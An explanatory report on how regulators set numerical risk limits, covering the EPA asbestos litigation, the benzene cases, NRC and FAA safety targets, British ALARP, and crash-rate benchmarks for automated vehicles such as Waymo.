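The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that present an unreasonable risk. Under the original Act, EPA had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect adequately. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fiber that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less.

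Those totals work out to an average of roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved. But the cost varied enormously between products, according to figures in the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
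| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | About 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban would prevent, at a lower cost per life, which made the whole ban look much cheaper per life saved than most of its parts. The court sent the rule back to EPA and said that the agency's willingness to spend $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review was meaningless.

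Besides cost, the court objected that EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation, and had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve. It held that EPA should have started with the mildest option in the Act and moved to stricter ones in turn, weighing the costs and benefits of each. The court would uphold a ban only if no milder option would reduce the risk enough.

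EPA had also refused to assess the risks of what people would use instead of asbestos. The court wrote that "a death is a death," whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. The likely replacements for asbestos pipe included PVC, and by EPA's own figures, PVC plants might be causing as many as 20 cancer deaths a year. Non-asbestos brakes might not work properly in older cars designed for asbestos brakes.

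The court and EPA also disagreed about how to count future deaths. EPA counted only the lives saved by the year 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and then argued that uncounted later lives justified the high costs. The court said EPA should have counted further ahead, which would raise the ban's estimated benefits. But it also told EPA to discount each life from the date of injury rather than the date of exposure, which would lower them. At EPA's rate of 3 percent a year, a death 30 years in the future counts as about 0.41 of a death today.

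### Protection or paralysis

Supporters of cost review argue that money spent on one small risk could save more lives elsewhere. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) cites a study that put the asbestos ban at $49 million per life saved. Workers in hazardous jobs accept about $5 million in extra wages for each expected death. For example, if 10,000 workers each took an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying for $500, one would be expected to die and the group would receive $5 million. The $49 million figure is far above the average implied by EPA's own totals and closer to the cost per life saved of banning asbestos pipe.

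Nakayama (1992) cites a judge's earlier complaint about similar spending, in which $7.6 million and 150 staff-years of work had gone into preventing one cancer death every 13 years. Within a week of the asbestos ruling, however, environmental groups were saying that it proved the Act could not control dangerous chemicals.

Later events support them. Rothschild (2024) recounts that EPA stopped using the Act to ban chemicals already on the market, while officials, campaigners and members of Congress argued for decades about why the asbestos rule had failed. EPA had estimated that the rule would save 148 lives over 13 years, or about 11 a year. Multiplying that by the years of delay would overstate the deaths, since many companies gave up asbestos without a ban, but some people probably died because of the delay.

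The court did catch serious mistakes. A rule that ignores weaker brakes could kill more people than it saves. But the duty to consider every milder option also defeated the best-supported part of the ban. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the judges said they might have upheld a ban on asbestos in new vehicles' brakes if EPA had properly considered the alternatives. EPA could have returned with a narrower rule covering just those brakes. Because it didn't try, the ruling looks more like a burden the agency chose not to take on than an absolute barrier.

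### Taking cost out of "unreasonable"

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and split the decision in two. EPA must first decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors." It must include the risk to groups in particular danger, such as workers and children. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk.

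Cost matters only at the second stage. EPA has to consider the economic effects of its options and, before a ban, whether practical substitutes will be available. It can use these factors to choose between a ban and strict workplace limits if both would remove the unreasonable risk. It generally can't leave the risk in place just because removing it would be expensive, although it can grant temporary exemptions for critical uses. The high cost of replacing asbestos pipe would therefore no longer count toward finding the risk reasonable.

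This gives "unreasonable" a different meaning from the one in consumer product law. The CPSC still weighs a risk against the cost of reducing it, while the EPA must judge whether a risk is unreasonable from the risk alone. Congress did not say how much risk is too much, and it kept the substantial evidence test.

EPA used its new powers in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos. The affected products include gaskets, replacement brakes and diaphragms, which are filters that chemical plants use to make chlorine (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). Companies have between a few months and several years to stop using them. EPA began reconsidering the rule in 2025 but stopped that July.

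On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban because none of the challengers had proved a right to sue. Chemical industry groups, which thought the rule went too far, had not shown which companies were their members when they filed the case. The United Steelworkers wanted more protection for people who handle gaskets but had not named any exposed members. A firefighters' group submitted evidence that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, a cancer strongly linked to asbestos, but the judges considered its claim of increased risk too speculative. The ban remains in force, though the court did not decide whether EPA's evidence was good enough.

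EPA did worse when the same court examined its evidence on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. The agency's 2024 rule banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and strictly limited the other 13. The Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule on September 15, 2026, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The court held that EPA had to judge the risk of each use separately instead of making one finding for the whole chemical. It also found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, and questioned why the agency needed an eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million when OSHA's was 25.

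A solvent may be fairly safe in a sealed factory system and deadly in a small bathroom. A single finding for the whole chemical lets EPA restrict both uses, while the court's approach of judging each use separately requires EPA to prove that each is dangerous. EPA's 2024 revision of its general procedures for risk evaluations also calls for a single finding. In September 2025 the agency proposed returning to separate findings and giving more weight to protective equipment. The methylene chloride ruling supports that change and would make the 2024 approach very hard to defend in the Fifth Circuit.

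### Who decides what "unreasonable" means

For 40 years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's experience. In the 1991 asbestos case, for example, the Fifth Circuit let EPA ignore the ban's effects on other countries, partly because that was a rational way to read the Act. A court today could accept that reading only if it concluded that it was the best one.

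*Loper Bright* leaves agencies more discretion when a statute uses a word like "unreasonable." The Supreme Court recognized that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion, and it mentioned "reasonable" as a term that can do so. Judges then decide how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it sensibly. EPA can therefore still argue that it may choose between two defensible levels of risk. But judges will decide for themselves whether EPA must consider each use of a chemical separately, because that is a question about what the Act means.

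*Loper Bright* also did not change how courts review facts. EPA's assumption about protective equipment was a factual claim, so it would have needed substantial evidence before 2024 too. If Congress told a future AI regulator to prevent "unreasonable risk" and expressly let it define the term, courts would probably give the regulator's definition considerable weight, but they would still examine the tests behind each restriction.

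## Numerical risk limits and the duty to reduce risk further

Congress often tells an agency to control a risk without saying how large a risk it means, and some agencies have responded by setting a numerical limit. British regulators also use numerical limits, but a British company that meets the limit must usually keep reducing the risk until another precaution would cost far more than it is worth.

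### When a risk is significant

In 1978 OSHA lowered its limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, and OSHA's policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe. It therefore chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that estimate but did not provide its own.

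The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people consider driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. Before setting a limit, OSHA had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk.

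Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor with 2 percent benzene in it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. He said the test was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and left the agency to judge risks between these two.

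The two examples differ less than they seem to, because one is about a single drink and the other is about repeated exposure. One drink carries a millionth of the gasoline risk. But someone who has ten a day for 70 years has about 255,000 drinks, and their total risk is about 1 in 3,900, or about a quarter of the gasoline risk.

The industry estimated two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, which is a risk of 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The Court did not say whether that risk was significant. OSHA lost because it had never determined that it was. In 1987 OSHA made a finding of significant risk and adopted the 1 part per million limit again. It has used a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as a guide to significance ever since.

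Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion with Stevens's examples, so a majority never endorsed the number. In the same part, the U.S. Supreme Court plurality suggested that OSHA could guard against setting a limit too high by requiring medical tests for workers exposed to levels below the limit, and tightening the limit if its assumptions turned out to be wrong.

### One in ten thousand near a chemical plant

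In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA had to regulate toxic air pollutants in two steps. The agency first had to decide what risk was acceptable, based only on health. It then had to set a standard with an "ample margin of safety", and in this second step it could consider cost.

EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) set numbers for both steps for plants and storage tanks that released benzene. In the first step, EPA considers a hypothetical neighbor who breathes the highest predicted concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. It presumes the risk is acceptable if the pollution adds no more than about 1 in 10,000 to that person's lifetime risk of cancer. In the second step, it tries to bring the added risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

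EPA chose 1 in 10,000 because it was lower than many common risks and in line with the agency's earlier decisions, not because any theory of acceptable risk led to that number. EPA had surveyed other risks in society, found lifetime chances of early death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and concluded that no single factor could define what was acceptable. It had also considered a limit of one cancer case a year and a much stricter first-step limit of 1 in a million.

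A factory cannot violate either number, because the only enforceable limit is the emission standard EPA finally sets. For plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, the highest individual risk was already about 2 in 100,000, and EPA expected one cancer case nationwide every 300 years. More controls would have cost about $200,000 a year, or $60 million per cancer case even if they had prevented every case, and EPA did not require them. Benzene storage tanks posed a risk of up to 4 in 10,000, so EPA required controls that would reduce it to 3 in 100,000.

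The number was never a general rule, even within the agency. EPA (1988) had announced that the framework would not apply to its other programs, because the court's ruling concerned only this part of the Clean Air Act.

Congress kept the approach when it rewrote the Act in 1990. EPA now sets standards based on the available technology and then assesses the "residual risk". In March 2026, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) proposed reading the Act to allow only one such assessment for each type of facility. The proposal would remove risk-based limits on ethylene oxide emissions from sterilization plants. EPA assessed those plants in 2006 and found the existing limits adequate. Its scientists later concluded that the gas was a much more potent carcinogen than previously thought, and the agency tightened the limits in 2024. If EPA's new reading is right, the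 agency can still update standards as technology improves, but it cannot apply its risk numbers a second time when the science changes.

### A tenth of one percent near a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, a phrase Congress did not define. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, engineers had no method for calculating a reactor's overall accident risk until a government study provided one in 1975. Before then, nobody could have expressed "adequate protection" as a number.

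After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, official inquiries told the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for, and its expert advisory committee proposed trial numbers in 1980. In 1986, after a two-year trial of an earlier version, the commission adopted two objectives. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

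In the 1980s, an American's chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first objective allowed about 1 in 2 million. The commission thought 0.1 percent was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but it did not claim that a slightly higher risk would be significant. A percentage is easy to explain to the public, but taken literally, it would let reactors become more dangerous whenever road deaths or drug overdoses increased.

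The goals are not binding. NRC staff later wrote that the policy "was not a regulation", and in 1990 the commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. Its staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether to require changes at existing plants. They also use a simpler benchmark, under which a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year.

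New licensing rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, come closer to a binding risk limit. Under eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, an applicant must show that its overall risk measures satisfy performance objectives. But the NRC left the 0.1 percent figures out of the rule, and Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rule for still lacking a clear definition of "safe enough". The firmest number is a radiation dose, which, like the three-second limit for mower blades, is a proxy that an engineer can check. For the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, the limit at the edge of the site's exclusion area is 25 rem over two hours, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

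### One in a billion in the air

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any system failure capable of destroying an airliner be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA interprets this as a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

European guidance explains where the one-in-a-billion figure came from. Regulators found from past accidents that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each. The figure therefore covers only one kind of failure, and the combined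 risk from all of them may be a hundred times higher.

The words "extremely improbable" are binding, while the number appears in an advisory circular that describes an acceptable way to comply. In practice, a manufacturer that ignored the number would struggle to get an aircraft approved.

But the number applies only to failures that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would quickly correct the aircraft if its MCAS software wrongly pushed the nose down, so it classified that failure as less serious. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

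### Gross disproportion

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators usually call this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

The leading interpretation of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when an underground road partly collapsed. The law required mine owners to secure such roads unless doing so was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to support every road in every mine. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with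 the sacrifice. The Coal Board lost because it could not prove that supporting this road would have been unreasonable by pointing to the cost of supporting every road.

The *Edwards* test weighs the same factors as the 1947 Hand formula but, unlike the formula, requires a company to take a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it would prevent. The company must also prove that any precaution it left out was not reasonably practicable.

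Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill ten workers, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A new shutoff valve would reduce the chance to 1 in 50,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years. The calculation goes as follows:

- The valve reduces the annual chance of an explosion by 0.00008.
- With ten deaths per explosion, it prevents an average of 0.0008 deaths a year, or 0.02 over 25 years.
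- If each death prevented is worth £2 million, the valve's benefit is £40,000.
- If a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the company must spend up to £120,000.

A valve costing £100,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit review like those American agencies carry out, but the British company would have to install it. If it cost £150,000, the company could leave it off.

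The result depends on the factor of three, but no court has set what the factor should be. With a factor of two, the company could refuse to install the £100,000 valve. Officials at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s suggested a factor of up to three for workers, and between two and ten for the public depending on the size of the risk. Many decisions don't require this arithmetic, because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, expects companies to follow established good practice first.

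### The three bands

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) placed the ALARP duty between two numbers. The figures are a person's annual risk of death.

| Band | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

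The approach grew out of the Sizewell inquiry, which asked HSE to explain what level of nuclear risk it would tolerate. HSE based the workers' limit on the risks of the most dangerous jobs in Britain. It made the public's limit ten times stricter because an industry imposes its risks on neighbors who have not chosen to work in it. A risk of 1 in a million is tiny compared with the other risks most people face.

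Most British industries are already well below the upper limit, so the argument is usually about what else a company should do. In the chemical plant example, a worker who was always on site would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the limit for workers, but the company still has to buy the valve. The numbers are also guidelines rather than law. A company that meets them can still be prosecuted for leaving out a reasonably practicable precaution, even in the lowest band, although HSE does not usually ask for more there.

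HSE's limit for the public and EPA's figure are both 1 in 10,000, but HSE counts the risk over a year and EPA counts it over a 70-year lifetime. EPA's figure is equivalent to about 1 in 700,000 a year, close to the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable. The comparison is rough because EPA counts cancer cases rather than deaths and assumes a hypothetical neighbor who never leaves home.

### The challenge from Brussels

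The European Commission argued that the British duty was too weak under a 1989 directive because Britain excused employers when a precaution would cost too much. The directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and lets countries relax that responsibility only for unforeseeable or exceptional events.

The EU's Court of Justice dismissed *Commission v. United Kingdom* (2007), holding that the directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" broke EU law. The ruling supports ALARP only weakly, because the Commission lost for lack of proof. But it did establish that a general duty to ensure safety does not automatically rule out considering cost, a point that has come up again in arguments over the EU's AI Act.

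The United States has a similar duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed removing it from its regulations. ALARA depends on a model that treats even very small doses as harmful, and the agency thinks the model may lead to excessive caution. It would replace ALARA with what it calls a "less-subjective, graded approach" to doses below the legal limits. Companies would then have a clearer idea of when they had done enough, which is the main thing ALARP leaves unclear.

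### One person's risk and everyone's

Most of these limits concern individual risk, the chance that a particular person will be harmed. Societal risk is about how many people could be harmed, and limiting one does not necessarily limit the other.

Suppose two factories each expose every neighbor to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year. One has ten neighbors and would kill someone about once in 10,000 years. The other has 100,000 neighbors and would kill an average of one person a year. A regulator should worry much more about the second factory, even though living beside either one is equally safe for an individual.

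EPA recognized this in its benzene policy, which allows the agency to reject a low individual risk if enough people are exposed to it. The NRC's cancer objective does not depend on how many people are affected, as the NRC's advisers pointed out in 1985, although its reference to "the population" makes it sound like a limit on societal risk. A reactor near a large city has the same 0.1 percent limit as one surrounded by farms.

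Those advisers had proposed a true societal limit in 1980, based on a comparison with coal. They cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of electricity, they suggested a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant, with a goal of fewer than two. The commission adopted only the general principle that nuclear power should be about as safe as its competitors or safer.

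HSE's guidance also treats the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, on the Thames, where many people lived close to oil and gas installations and officials had studied the danger in detail. If each accident killed exactly 50 people, a plant at the limit would cause an average of one death every 100 years. Few people would demand the closure of a factory where an accident killed one person every 100 years, so the criterion treats 50 deaths together as worse than 50 separate deaths.

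The NRC's advisers wanted to account for this preference by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 100 people would then count as about 250 deaths. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole town, which are good reasons for some extra weight. But a regulator that spends more to prevent 100 deaths in one accident than 100 deaths in separate ones will save fewer lives with the same money. The NRC left the extra weight out of its final objectives.

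### How engineers estimate rare failures

Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers estimate how often a rare accident will happen by breaking it down into more common failures that they can count.

Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once every ten years and then needs at least one of two emergency pumps. Maintenance records show that each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in 10,000 attempts, so the reactor will lose outside power and both pumps about once in 100,000 years.

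The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in 20 has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a flood, both will fail at least once in 2,000 attempts. The accident is then at least five times as likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

This method works best when companies use the same parts for many years and report their failures. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades, so a fault in one helps engineers correct their estimates for the rest. Nuclear engineers have much less experience to check their estimates against. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and five have had major meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 years of reactor operation, compared with the NRC's benchmark of one per 10,000,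 although most of those reactors were not subject to American rules.

Some risks do not fit the method at all. The 1983 trial version of the NRC's goals excluded sabotage because the agency had no basis for measuring it. Unlike a pump failure, sabotage can be timed to do the most damage. The NRC history also records the advisers' warning that existing methods mostly analyzed a plant's design and did little to assess how well people ran it.

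*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that several researchers have tried to adapt nuclear and aviation methods to frontier AI, but that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. A developer can count how often a model gives a dangerous answer in a test. But the developer may replace the model within months, and it has nothing like the pump's maintenance records from which to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Many of the worst scenarios also involve deliberate misuse, the kind of risk the NRC left out. Anyone who proposes a numerical threshold for frontier AI has to explain how a developer could show that its model is below it.

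## The human driver as a safety benchmark for automated vehicles

Driving software comes closer than any other AI product to having a legal limit on its risk before release. Police record human drivers' crashes and governments estimate how far people drive, so a regulator can ask whether the software is at least as safe as a human driver. But the regulator must first decide what kind of human driver to compare it with.

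### Which driver to compare

The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered three safety standards for automated vehicles, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest.

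The average driver is the easiest benchmark to measure but sets a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10 percent of all miles and have 40 percent of the crashes. Everyone else would then crash a third less often per mile than the average driver. Software that crashed 20 percent less often than the average driver would still crash 20 percent more often than an unimpaired, attentive one.

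Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the "careful and competent" human driver as its safety benchmark. British courts are already familiar with this standard because motorists commit an offense if they drive below the level expected of a competent and careful driver.

Waymo's engineers use a narrower benchmark, a computer model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. They can put this model into a simulated emergency and see whether it avoids the crash. Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention, so the engineers can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers.

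Engineering standards use a more general test, the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls this principle central to two of the main car safety standards, ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and SOTIF, which deals with systems that cause danger even when they work as designed. The phrase sets no limit by itself. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that a developer needs acceptance criteria that define which level of risk is unreasonable. Matching a human driver can be one such criterion.

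### The rules in late 2026

Under the British Act, a vehicle needs authorization before it can drive itself on public roads without a person monitoring it. The transport secretary must decide whether the vehicle can travel safely and legally, paying particular regard to a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

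The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026 and took comments until September 9. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

Most of the ten draft principles describe good driving, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. None sets a maximum crash rate. The UK government considered requiring automated vehicles to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that Britain would for some time have too few driverless miles to test such a target. Local collision records are also unreliable in places, and crash statistics arrive too late to help with release decisions.

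British officials have instead adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which it would compare with a driver good enough to train as an examiner. The British government expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to improve road safety. That is plausible, but software that drives well in every situation an examiner thinks of can still make a mistake that no licensed driver would make.

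Some people wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent". The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that imposing one might delay the safety benefits of automated vehicles by adding to what manufacturers must do under international rules.

Those rules would come from a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer would also have to show that its system is free from unreasonable risk, using test results, a documented safety argument and a system for monitoring its vehicles on the road. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

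In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but it does not set a minimum level of safety. The agency uses the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. States can also require permission before release, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved amended operating conditions for Waymo in November 2025.

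### What the crash records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with average drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
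|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human baseline. Waymo builds the baseline from police records for ordinary cars on local streets, excluding freeways, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent.

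Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, probably largely because of other drivers. A separate study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often.

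That study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, is an independent check on Waymo's figures. The researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of about 60 to 76 percent if chance is the only source of error.

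IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 35 percent reduction in crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes over different years and construct the human baseline differently. Both find that Waymo's cars are safer overall, but the estimated benefit in a single city depends on the method. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed at a rate 4 percent higher than human drivers, though the sample was small.

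Neither study compares Waymo with careful and competent drivers, the standard Britain has chosen, but Waymo's margin is large enough that this may not matter. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs. The result applies only to Waymo, on the streets it has chosen to serve. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

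### Why deaths require so many miles

Suppose a fleet is truly 20 percent safer than human drivers. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 77 crashes, the fleet would have about 62 on average. Chance alone could move that number up or down by about 15, since the usual 95 percent margin is roughly twice the square root of the count. The fleet's advantage of 15 crashes is therefore just large enough to distinguish from chance. The distance needed to detect it depends on how often human drivers have the type of crash being measured.

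| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed for 77 events |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | About 20 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | About 370 million |
| Death | About 0.012 | More than 6 billion |

The death rate is a rough national figure, based on about 37,000 road deaths and 3.2 trillion miles of driving a year, and the rate on city streets will differ. Even so, showing a 20 percent reduction in deaths would take more than 20 times the distance Waymo has driven.

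A larger improvement can be detected over fewer miles. Over 271.3 million miles, average drivers would be involved in crashes causing about three deaths. A fleet no safer than average drivers would have no deaths about 4 percent of the time, so a record of no deaths would be fairly good evidence that the fleet is safer. But it would have one or none about 18 percent of the time, so a single death would leave it unclear whether the fleet is safer. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate result on fatal crashes, and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

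Simulation can fill part of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulation represents the road and the people on it.

Mileage is also most informative about software already on the road. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyze for each release. A new release may drive differently, and the company has to decide whether that release is safe before it has a crash record.

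### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether its software is free of unreasonable risk. Several of them compare the software with people. One compares its predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with an adjusted human rate. Another compares its performance in simulated conflicts started by other road users with that of a reference driver, such as the attentive driver in Waymo's model.

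Other criteria cover how the car behaves in particular situations, including how well it follows traffic laws, how it acts around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often it stops where it should not. Waymo also looks for rare situations that could cause severe injuries and checks how quickly it is still finding new ones. The remaining criteria cover hardware and software faults, cybersecurity, unresolved bugs, and monitoring after release.

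The people responsible for each method recommend targets before the evaluation begins and later report how the release performed. A committee of senior leaders reviews their reports and advises a Safety Board, which makes the final decision. The board can approve a release with limits on where the cars go, what weather they drive in and how many miles they cover. It can also introduce the software gradually across the fleet. If the crash rate stays the same, halving the permitted mileage halves the expected number of crashes but does not make each trip safer.

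Waymo makes a qualitative final judgment from the twelve results instead of combining them into one number. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet produce a fully quantitative total for so many different sources of harm. They also do not publish Waymo's targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. An outsider can therefore see what kinds of evidence the company considers but not how much risk it accepts.

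### What a good average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue that being safer than human drivers on average does not prove that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe. A car with an excellent record can still drive negligently in particular situations or shift risk from one group of people to another.

Suppose human drivers in a city would seriously injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians in a year, while automated cars covering the same miles would seriously injure 10 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. A standard based only on total injuries would approve the automated cars, because the total falls by 60 percent. But pedestrian injuries rise by 50 percent, and many pedestrians never chose to ride in an automated car.

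Waymo's figures show no such shift between drivers and pedestrians, since injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93 percent. The figures are less informative about smaller groups, such as children or wheelchair users, and they leave out dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo reported no collisions when its cars drove past stopped school buses, so the fault did not worsen its crash rate, although a human driver could be ticketed for doing the same despite a clean record.

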